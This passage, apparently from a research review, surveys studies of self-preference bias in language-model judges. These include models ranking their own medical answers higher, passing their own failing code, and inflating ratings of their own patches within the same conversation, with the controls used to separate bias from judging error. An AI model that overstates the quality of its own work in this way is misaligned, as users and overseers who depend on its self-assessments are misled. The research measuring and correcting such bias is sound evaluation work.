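A more direct approach keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted through OpenEvidence. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

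For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

D = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive D means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Suppose a model ranks its answer 2nd, and the other seven models rank it 2nd, 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th and 7th. The average of those seven ranks is 4, so D = 4 − 2 = +2. Writing well does not raise D, because all the judges see the same answer. A model that writes poorly can still show self-preference. If the others rank its answer 7th on average and it ranks the answer 6th, D is +1, even though it ranked five other answers above its own.

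All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The average ranks in the table follow from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Self-preference (places) | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
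| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to first, while the other models ranked them slightly below the middle. Claude Opus 5 showed much less self-preference, but it could hardly have shown more, because the other models already ranked its answers second on average. Careless judging would not produce this pattern, because a judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, which would make the strongest writers look biased against themselves.

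The last column matters more for calibration because, if the other seven models are the target raters, it gives the average signed error of each model's self-ratings. GPT-5.6 Terra understated the quality of its answers by 0.75 points but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It probably marks every answer strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest. Terra would give users scores that are too low by the other models' standards, but would be biased towards its own answers when asked to choose the best one. Self-preference and overstatement therefore need separate tests.

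When Ansari and colleagues gave the judges no scoring criteria, self-preference averaged 1.26 places on 100 of the questions. On 200 questions, it fell from 1.24 places to 1.15 when the judges saw who had written each answer. Self-preference was positive in every medical specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would produce.

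Self-preference was about half as large in simulated consultations. Each model played the physician in 200 teaching cases, and a separate model, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. The same eight models then ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Average self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

The outside judges in all these comparisons were also language models, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed a blinded review by physicians. The results show that Sol's judgments of its own answers differ from those of seven other models, but not that Sol's are wrong, since they might reflect merits that the others miss. Each outside panel included the closest relative of the model that wrote the answers, which may have made self-preference look smaller than it was.

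### Differences between models and tests

Some models still overrate their own answers when the judgment is broken into many small questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 such criteria, and compared each of twelve judges with the majority vote of five models. After they allowed for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick was within 0.2 points of the majority vote, and Gemma 3 12B underrated its own answers by 2.1 points.

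GPT-5's bonus came from many small lenient judgments. When the reference marked a criterion as failed, GPT-5 marked it as met 8.3% of the time for its own answers and 5.4% of the time for those of unrelated models. The results also depended on whose votes made up the reference. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, and against that reference it was no more lenient towards itself than towards others. When Pombal and colleagues removed its family's vote, it was 1.26 times as lenient towards itself as towards others.

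Self-preference appeared even where a program could check every criterion. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler than other models', but in three of four groups of programs that were about equally hard to judge, it was still 7 to 15 times as lenient towards its own programs as towards other models' programs. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges were only slightly more lenient towards themselves. Judges favoured their own answers to these instructions more when they compared two answers than when they assessed each one separately, so experiments with paired answers may exaggerate the problem for a model that rates a single piece of work.

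Other tests have found that some models rate their own answers much lower than other judges do, and some much higher. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had ten models judge pairs of answers and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On one set of difficult prompts, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 open-ended prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. These percentages depend on the Elo scale's arbitrary starting point, so their signs are more informative than their sizes.

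GPT-4o favoured itself in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which used different tasks and compared it with human raters. Treating self-preference as a fixed trait of a model and correcting all its self-ratings by the same amount would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that pulls every judge towards the group's consensus, which reduced the range on their second set to between −15% and +4%. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, they warn that the consensus will preserve any bias most judges share.

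### Familiar wording, self-recognition and length

Several researchers suspect that models favour text whose wording is familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model would be likely to write the same words. If a model gives each word of a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on conversations in which users had voted for one of two models' answers. They first measured self-preference by comparing eight models' judgements with those votes. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the rival's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three models had negative differences, meaning they agreed with users more often when users preferred the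 rival's answer. If the votes were right, GPT-4 showed unearned self-preference in 57.5% of the cases where users preferred the rival's answer, because it favoured its own answer even though it was worse.

However, some of the users' votes may have been wrong. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and users vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. Users then choose the rival's answer in 180 pairs, and are mistaken in 90 of them. A judge that was always right would agree with users in only 50% of those pairs, compared with 99% of the pairs where they chose the model's answer. The difference would be 0.49 without any bias. Users preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of its pairs, so mistaken votes could explain a large part of the 0.52 difference.

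Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models they could test favoured familiar text more strongly than users did. Those four treated their own answers and other models' answers alike when the difference in perplexity was the same. This is good evidence that familiar wording is a cause of self-preference, but only in small early models. The researchers could not get perplexity values for GPT-4, which had shown the largest self-preference.

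Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2, so wording accounted for much of the gap, although some remained. The rubric study found less support for this explanation. Even among the programs that each judge found most familiar, nine open models were 1.48 times as lenient towards their own as towards others. On medical answers the figure was 1.03, so there was little self-preference to explain.

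The evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference is also mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine models whether they had written each text. On coding problems, the models were 1.88 times as lenient towards their own programs when they recognised them, and stricter than usual (0.72) when they did not. But a model probably recognises the programs that are most typical of it, so typical features could explain both the recognition and the leniency. If recognition were the main cause, telling the judges which model wrote each answer should have strengthened self-preference in the medical study, but it slightly weakened it. Perhaps the judges already recognised their own answers, or tried to correct for bias when they saw their own names.

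Judges clearly favor longer answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But a preference shared by every judge doesn't affect the fixed-answer comparison, because it raises the author's ranking and the outside rankings equally. It would matter only if the models that wrote longer answers also favored length more than the others did. Models showed less self-preference than usual on their longer answers to physicians' questions, but more on their longer consultations. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length left their estimates almost unchanged.

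### The same taste in writing and judging

All of this could happen without favouritism. A model tends to write answers that its training has led it to treat as good. If it later judges by the same standard, it will rate its own answer higher than a judge with other standards would, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

Suppose model A gives most weight to thoroughness and model B to brevity, and each writes accordingly. A panel of readers gives the two qualities equal weight.

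| | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 9 | 5 |
| Brevity | 5 | 9 |
| A's rating (70% thoroughness, 30% brevity) | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B's rating (30% thoroughness, 70% brevity) | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| The panel's rating (50% each) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Both models prefer their own answer, and a fixed-answer comparison would show a self-preference of 1.6 points for each, even though neither model's ranking depends on who wrote the answers.

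Several findings fit this explanation. Models favoured their own answers without seeing names, and rewriting the answers in a common style reduced the effect. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data. The models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for versions that the two developers had trained separately. Models from the same family, which are likely to have similar tastes, often favour one another. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports this in some families among 12 models that scored image captions, and suggests that shared components may be the reason.

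A similar explanation could apply to the coding problems, where taste should not matter. A misunderstanding that leads a model to write a faulty program can also lead it to judge that the program works.

Shared taste cannot explain why GPT-4 changed its preference on XSUM when the labels on the same texts changed. It also does not easily explain why some models underrate themselves. Such a model may be unable to write well enough to meet its own standards, or training may have made it especially strict about faults it often commits.

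In the example, A rates its answer 7.8 and the panel rates it 7.0, so A overstates by 0.8 points. This misleads a reader equally whether the innocent explanation is correct or A deliberately favoured itself.

The overstatement grows when a model chooses among several drafts. Suppose it writes ten drafts that the panel would all rate 6, and its own ratings vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The draft it rates highest will get about 7.5 from the model on average, but still only 6 from the panel. A test on drafts picked at random would find no overall bias, because the model's ratings of all ten drafts average about 6.

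A model that forecast the panel's rating would avoid this error by reporting 6 for every draft, even the one it liked most. If the drafts differed in quality, it could choose the one with the highest forecast without overstating its quality, because a good forecast would already allow for the model's own taste. The judges in these experiments gave their own verdicts and were not asked to forecast anyone else's. The results therefore show how far a model's opinion of its work differs from other opinions, but not whether the model could have predicted the difference.

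## Experiments that separate bias towards oneself from error in judging

A judge model can seem to favour its own work because it judges badly. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that process both images and text graded one another's conversations. Even after adjustments for each judge's leniency and the average grade each model's work received, all eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points.

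Suppose a judge cannot tell good work from bad and gives every conversation 50 points. If the average grade for all work is also 50, this judge is neither lenient nor strict. But if the panel gives the judge's own work an average of 40, the calculation yields 10 points of self-preference, even though the judge gave all work the same score. This error is largest for models whose own work is weak, so some of Qwen's 12.9 points may come from poor judgment.

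Researchers can test whether a judge is biased towards its own work by replacing its answer with an equally poor one from another model and checking whether the judge rates it just as generously. They can also keep the text the same and change only whether it appears as the judge's own earlier turn in the conversation.

### Earned and unearned self-preference

When a task has a known answer, we can check whether a model is right to prefer its own response. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programming tasks. (This is a different team from the one that devised the DBG score.) Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders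 and could declare a tie.

When exactly one of the two answers is right, a judge's preference for its own answer is earned only if that answer is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the times a judge chose its own answer the preference was earned, and how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

Both rates tended to rise with the model's ability. On the maths problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's preference for itself was earned. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on factual questions. On programming tasks, the link between ability and unearned self-preference was weaker.

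These two results are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose that exactly one answer is right on each of 1,000 problems, and that the judge wrote the right answer to 960 of them. If it chooses its own answer on 950 of those 960 problems and on 34 of the other 40, then 950 of its 984 choices of its own answer, or 97%, are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 85% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Someone reading a self-rating relies on the model to detect those 40 mistakes.

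Judges showed less unearned self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and models trained to reason at length showed the least. The improvement was larger for maths and programming than for factual questions, where reasoning helps less if the model doesn't know the fact.

None of this shows that authorship itself affects a model's judgment. The misunderstanding behind a model's wrong answer may also lead it to accept the same answer from anyone else. Strong models also fail mostly on the hardest problems, where they are likely to misjudge any answer, whoever wrote it.

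### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with an added control. They began with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own answer anyway. For each of these questions, they found a third model whose answer had also lost to the reference. They put this answer in place of the judge's and asked the judge to choose again. The measure of self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

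T = E[s(own answer, reference) − s(third model's answer, reference)]

Here s(a, b) is the probability that the judge chooses a over b, and E is the average over the questions on which both answers lose to the reference. If several third models qualified, the researchers averaged over them. A judge that is equally likely to be fooled by a bad answer no matter which model wrote it gets a T of zero, however often it is fooled.

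On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 22.3%. The difference T was 11.9 points, so it must have chosen other models' worse answers with an average probability of 10.4%. The table gives some of the other results, with the fourth column calculated by the same subtraction.

| Judge | Task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
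|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General instructions | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General instructions | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
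| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing, and it treated its own answers no differently from anyone else's. The larger Qwen models made fewer mistakes, but the share of mistakes that favoured their own answers grew with model size. Ranking these five judges by how often they chose their own answer when it was worse would therefore put them in almost the opposite order from their actual bias.

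Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% on maths is not comparable with the 86% above, because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its final verdicts. It also comes from only 20 problems. Still, a 20-point difference suggests that this model's preference for its own wrong answers was not due only to a general weakness at judging hard maths.

The paper's headline figure, 89.6%, has a different meaning in the abstract than in the introduction. In the abstract, it is the share of all measured self-preference that belongs to the statistically significant cases. In the introduction, it is the average share that the judge's uncertainty explains. The results support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and task in the results table, excluding the news summaries, the average relative drop from the original self-preference figure to T is 89.6%, which leaves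 only about a tenth of the original as a sign of bias towards oneself.

This average includes drops of more than 100%, which occur when a judge is harder on its own bad answers than on other models'. Counting these drops as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. On average, the judges chose their own worse answers with a probability of about 39% and other models' worse answers with a probability of about 34%, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

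Discounting every earlier finding of self-preference by 90% would be a mistake, because the starting figure here is an error rate on which even a judge tossing a coin would score 50%. Other measures already exclude much of this error. The medical study, for example, compared how a model and seven outside judges ranked the same answer.

The control also assumes that the two bad answers are equally bad, but the researchers know only that both lost to the same reference. To check the matching, they compared the judges' overall success rates with those of the models that supplied the substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.85. Results were similar when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those from models of similar ability. For general instructions, however, three other language models decided which answer was worse. For the news summaries, GPT-5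 decided alone, and GPT-4's surprising −22.8 is based on 104 cases.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of reasoning, some judges became less biased, but Qwen models often became more biased. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because reasoning can help a judge recognise more right answers without making it fairer in the cases where it is still mistaken.

The difference left after the subtraction averaged about 7 points on general instructions, which are more open-ended, and 2 points on maths, although the judges were not all the same. One possible reason is that a model writes and judges with the same taste. Changing the competitor removes errors the judge would make about anyone's work, but not the effect of this shared taste.

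### Good judges that still favour themselves

Self-preference can also be strong in models that are good at telling better answers from worse ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had twenty models respond to 100 prompts, most of them requests for a piece of writing, information or an explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of ten. Each of the twenty models then compared 100 pairs of other responses whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models picked the higher-scoring response at least 80% of the time.

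Yang and colleagues measured bias using pairs of responses whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each model compared its own response with another twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated response both times when neither response was its own.

| Judge | Picks the clearly better response | Chooses its own response over an equal | Baseline without its own responses | Bias (points) |
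|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of the twenty models at recognising the clearly better response, and it also had the strongest bias towards itself. Of the thirteen good judges, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 were equally good at recognising the better response but differed in bias by 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly overrated its own answers when it graded them against medical rubrics, but strongly favoured other models here. A developer therefore can't infer a model's bias from its skill as a judge,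 its family, or a test on another kind of task.

The baseline allows for a judge's indecision but does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. If a judge consistently prefers one response in a pair, it consistently rejects the other, and the formula counts each response in turn as the designated one. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. LongCat did so for about 87% of the pairs, so a fair but equally decisive judge would choose its own response about 43% of the time. A judge's preference for its own style remains in the measured bias.

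The near-equal pairs are also only roughly equal. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same response, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that the researchers treated as a tie. A strong model's response may therefore be better than a weaker model's response with the same score, and some of the preference for it would then be justified. Three experts grouped responses by quality in a set of deliberately hard cases, and they agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

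Comparing responses on separate criteria reduced the bias of four models that favoured themselves by 31.5% on average. The models chose the better response on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decided the winner. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first was less reliable and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

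### The same work in two conversations

To remove taste from the comparison, a researcher can have the same model rate exactly the same text twice. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with patches, which are small changes to a program that fix a reported problem. The problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that settle whether a patch works. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of ten in three settings:

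- in the same reply, straight after writing it
- in its next turn, with the patch in its own previous turn
- in a new conversation, where the user pasted in the patch without saying that the model had written it.

The patch was the same each time, so the model's taste and its understanding of the problem were also the same. Any consistent difference between the ratings comes from where the patch appeared. The difference is called self-attribution bias if the model rates text more favourably when it appears to be the model's own earlier turn.

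Ratings made in a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one was about 1% in a new conversation and 11% in the same reply.

A uniform increase would not have lowered the AUROC. When Khullar and colleagues plotted GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, they found that the ratings of failing patches had risen most. A developer could not correct these ratings by subtracting a constant, because a constant large enough to correct the failing patches' ratings would make the working patches' ratings too low.

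The bias was also much weaker when a model rated text it had not written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a conversation that presented them as Claude's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across other pairs of models, the inflation was also concentrated in models rating their own patches. The text's position in the conversation is therefore not enough to explain the effect. Recognition of familiar text is not enough either, because a model could recognise its own patch just as easily in a new conversation, so the effect seems to depend on both.

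Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues pasted risky patches into new conversations and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions.

Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. In one test, ten models rated how harmful essays about ethical dilemmas were, first presented as neutral text and then as if the models had written them. Three became more lenient on average, Claude 3.5 Haiku by the most (0.74 points out of ten). The other seven became stricter, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. However, the models had not written these essays, and the results for patches suggest that this matters. When models wrote short stories about personal dilemmas and rated them for harm, their ratings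 again tended to shift most in their favour on the stories they had written. Neither test measured the quality of the writing.

Studies have found conflicting results on whether a new conversation helps models find errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error that comes from outside but fail to correct the same error in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so at least some of them had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

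In contrast, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found almost no benefit from a fresh start. A model reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with patches. The reviewer in the new session did not see the original request, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Song also discarded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not verify the remaining same-model records. Still, the result suggests that starting a new conversation won't help much if the model is unable to detect the errors.

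### Labels on creative work and research proposals

Stated authorship mattered more in the best test on work without an answer key. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program correctly identified the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

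Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, self-preference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, so poor discrimination between selections had again looked like bias. Different models may still have opposite biases that cancel out in the average, since a further analysis found that judges varied considerably.

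The researchers next paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and labeled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's, and the true source had no detectable effect. Compared with their ratings without labels, most judges gave higher scores to work described as their own and lower scores to work described as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

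They repeated the test with research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

These results conflict less with those of Khullar and colleagues than they appear to. In the study of patches, a difference of up to half a point out of ten counted as small, and the effect on research proposals would be well below that. Chae and colleagues had thousands of ratings to detect such an effect with. Labels probably have a small effect in many settings, but rating one's own work in the conversation that produced it can have a much larger one, at least for code.

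Chae and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we cannot tell which label led to the better calibrated rating. The lower rating under the label "another language model" may be closer to the rating readers would give, or it may be an unfair penalty. The experiment shows only that the model's rating depends on a phrase that gives no information about the quality of the work.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

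One explanation for self-attribution bias is that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simple questions about the latitude of cities. The model Gemma 3 12B chose between two answers, sometimes received advice, and then chose again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first choice and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first choice and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

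A model's stated confidence may partly express this kind of commitment. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline to answer a question, even after they accounted for the probability the model gave its answer. But stated confidence was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

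Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, then compared the two roles directly. A model answered a question and stated its confidence without knowing what would follow. Later, it saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The analysis compares how well the earlier confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

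gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of eight models, four sets of questions and several ways of asking. It was just as large in models that reason at length. The average gap was close to zero for the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer.

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model submits every answer for which its stated confidence exceeds 60%, confidence will predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. In the four models that don't reason at length, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Some of the confidence these models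 state is therefore a willingness to stand by the answer that carries no further information about whether it is right.

All these questions had answer keys. If the same holds for a short story, an "8 out of 10" would partly mean that the model is ready to submit the story, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to publish it. The effect could be larger for stories, because a model has less evidence when nothing in the text is strictly right or wrong. But nobody has yet compared a model's rating of a story with both the model's later decision to submit it and readers' ratings.

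### What carries over to work without an answer key

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect unearned self-preference in subjective work too. First, the likely causes, such as familiarity with one's own style, are properties of the model rather than the task. Second, many subjective tasks have checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay.

The second reason is convincing for essays and research plans but applies less to fiction. The first is harder to assess, because most of the unearned self-preference on tasks with answer keys turned out to be ordinary judging error. For stories, the nearest equivalent is a difference in taste between the model and its readers. This difference affects the model's ratings of everyone's stories but usually favours its own.

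Researchers can still distinguish earned from unearned self-preference in such work if they treat the target raters' judgment as correct. They could take stories that a panel of readers ranked below a reference story and test whether the model judges its own more leniently than other models' equally low-ranked stories. The studies above mostly used language models as the panel, but Roytburg and colleagues recommend human judgments for future tests.

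A developer can measure self-attribution bias without gold judgments by having a model rate 200 of its stories twice, once in the conversations that produced them and once in new ones. If the first ratings average 8.1 and the second 7.2, rating a story in its original conversation raises the score by 0.9 points on average. The developer needs readers' scores only to find out which set of ratings is better calibrated. The results for code favour the ratings from new conversations, but if a model is too strict in new conversations, its ratings in the original ones could be closer to readers' scores.

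### How to ask for a self-rating

On present evidence, the safest way to get a judgment of quality is to paste the finished work into a new conversation without saying who wrote it. This avoids both the large effect that Khullar's team found for patches and the smaller effect of labels. The original request should be included, because a reader cannot tell whether a speech suits its occasion without knowing the occasion. Describing the work as another model's to get a stricter rating is a poor substitute, because the label can push the score too low.

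The question put to the model should name the target raters and ask what score they would give, or how likely they are to prefer the work to a particular alternative. A model asked "How confident are you in this?" may instead report how ready it is to commit. None of these experiments tested whether asking for a forecast produces better ratings, so this advice is based on the definition of calibration and on Kumaran's results for factual questions. Asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and clarity may also help, but the evidence comes from comparisons between two responses, not from scores for a single one.

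A model has the same tastes and knowledge in a new conversation, so if it wrongly believes that a research plan's main method works, it will probably believe so again. A different model may notice other problems. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

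A model that sees only a finished report in a new conversation also lacks information from the original one, such as whether the model that wrote it read every source, which figures were guesses, and how many attempts failed before one worked. A user has to ask about these things in the original conversation, where the model may be most inclined to defend its work, and then check the answers against a log of what it did.

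## Comparisons of model ratings with human experts

A model that rates its own work in a new conversation still has the same taste, so its rating can be wrong if readers' taste differs. Researchers can look for these differences without collecting self-ratings, by having a model and a group of people rate the same work. A model that cannot predict what editors think of other people's stories is unlikely to predict what they will think of its own. Success with other people's stories is weaker evidence than failure, because a model's own stories already follow its taste.

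### A judge that gave almost everything a 5

For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) drew 100 human stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from Reddit. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. Then 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. The volunteers included professors, students and people outside universities, and only three held a doctorate.

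The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had written none of the stories. It rated each quality in a separate conversation and went through the whole set three times.

| Quality | Volunteers, human stories | Volunteers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
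| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The volunteers saw little difference between the two sets. They rated the AI stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration, whereas the judge rated them significantly higher for all eleven qualities. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The novelty scores support this conclusion, since the judge favoured AI stories by 0.70 points and the volunteers by only 0.15. For creativity, however, the two gaps are almost the same (0.10 and 0.11). For elaboration, the judge's gap is smaller than the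 volunteers' because it gave the human stories an average of 4.86 out of 5, which left little room to score the AI stories higher.

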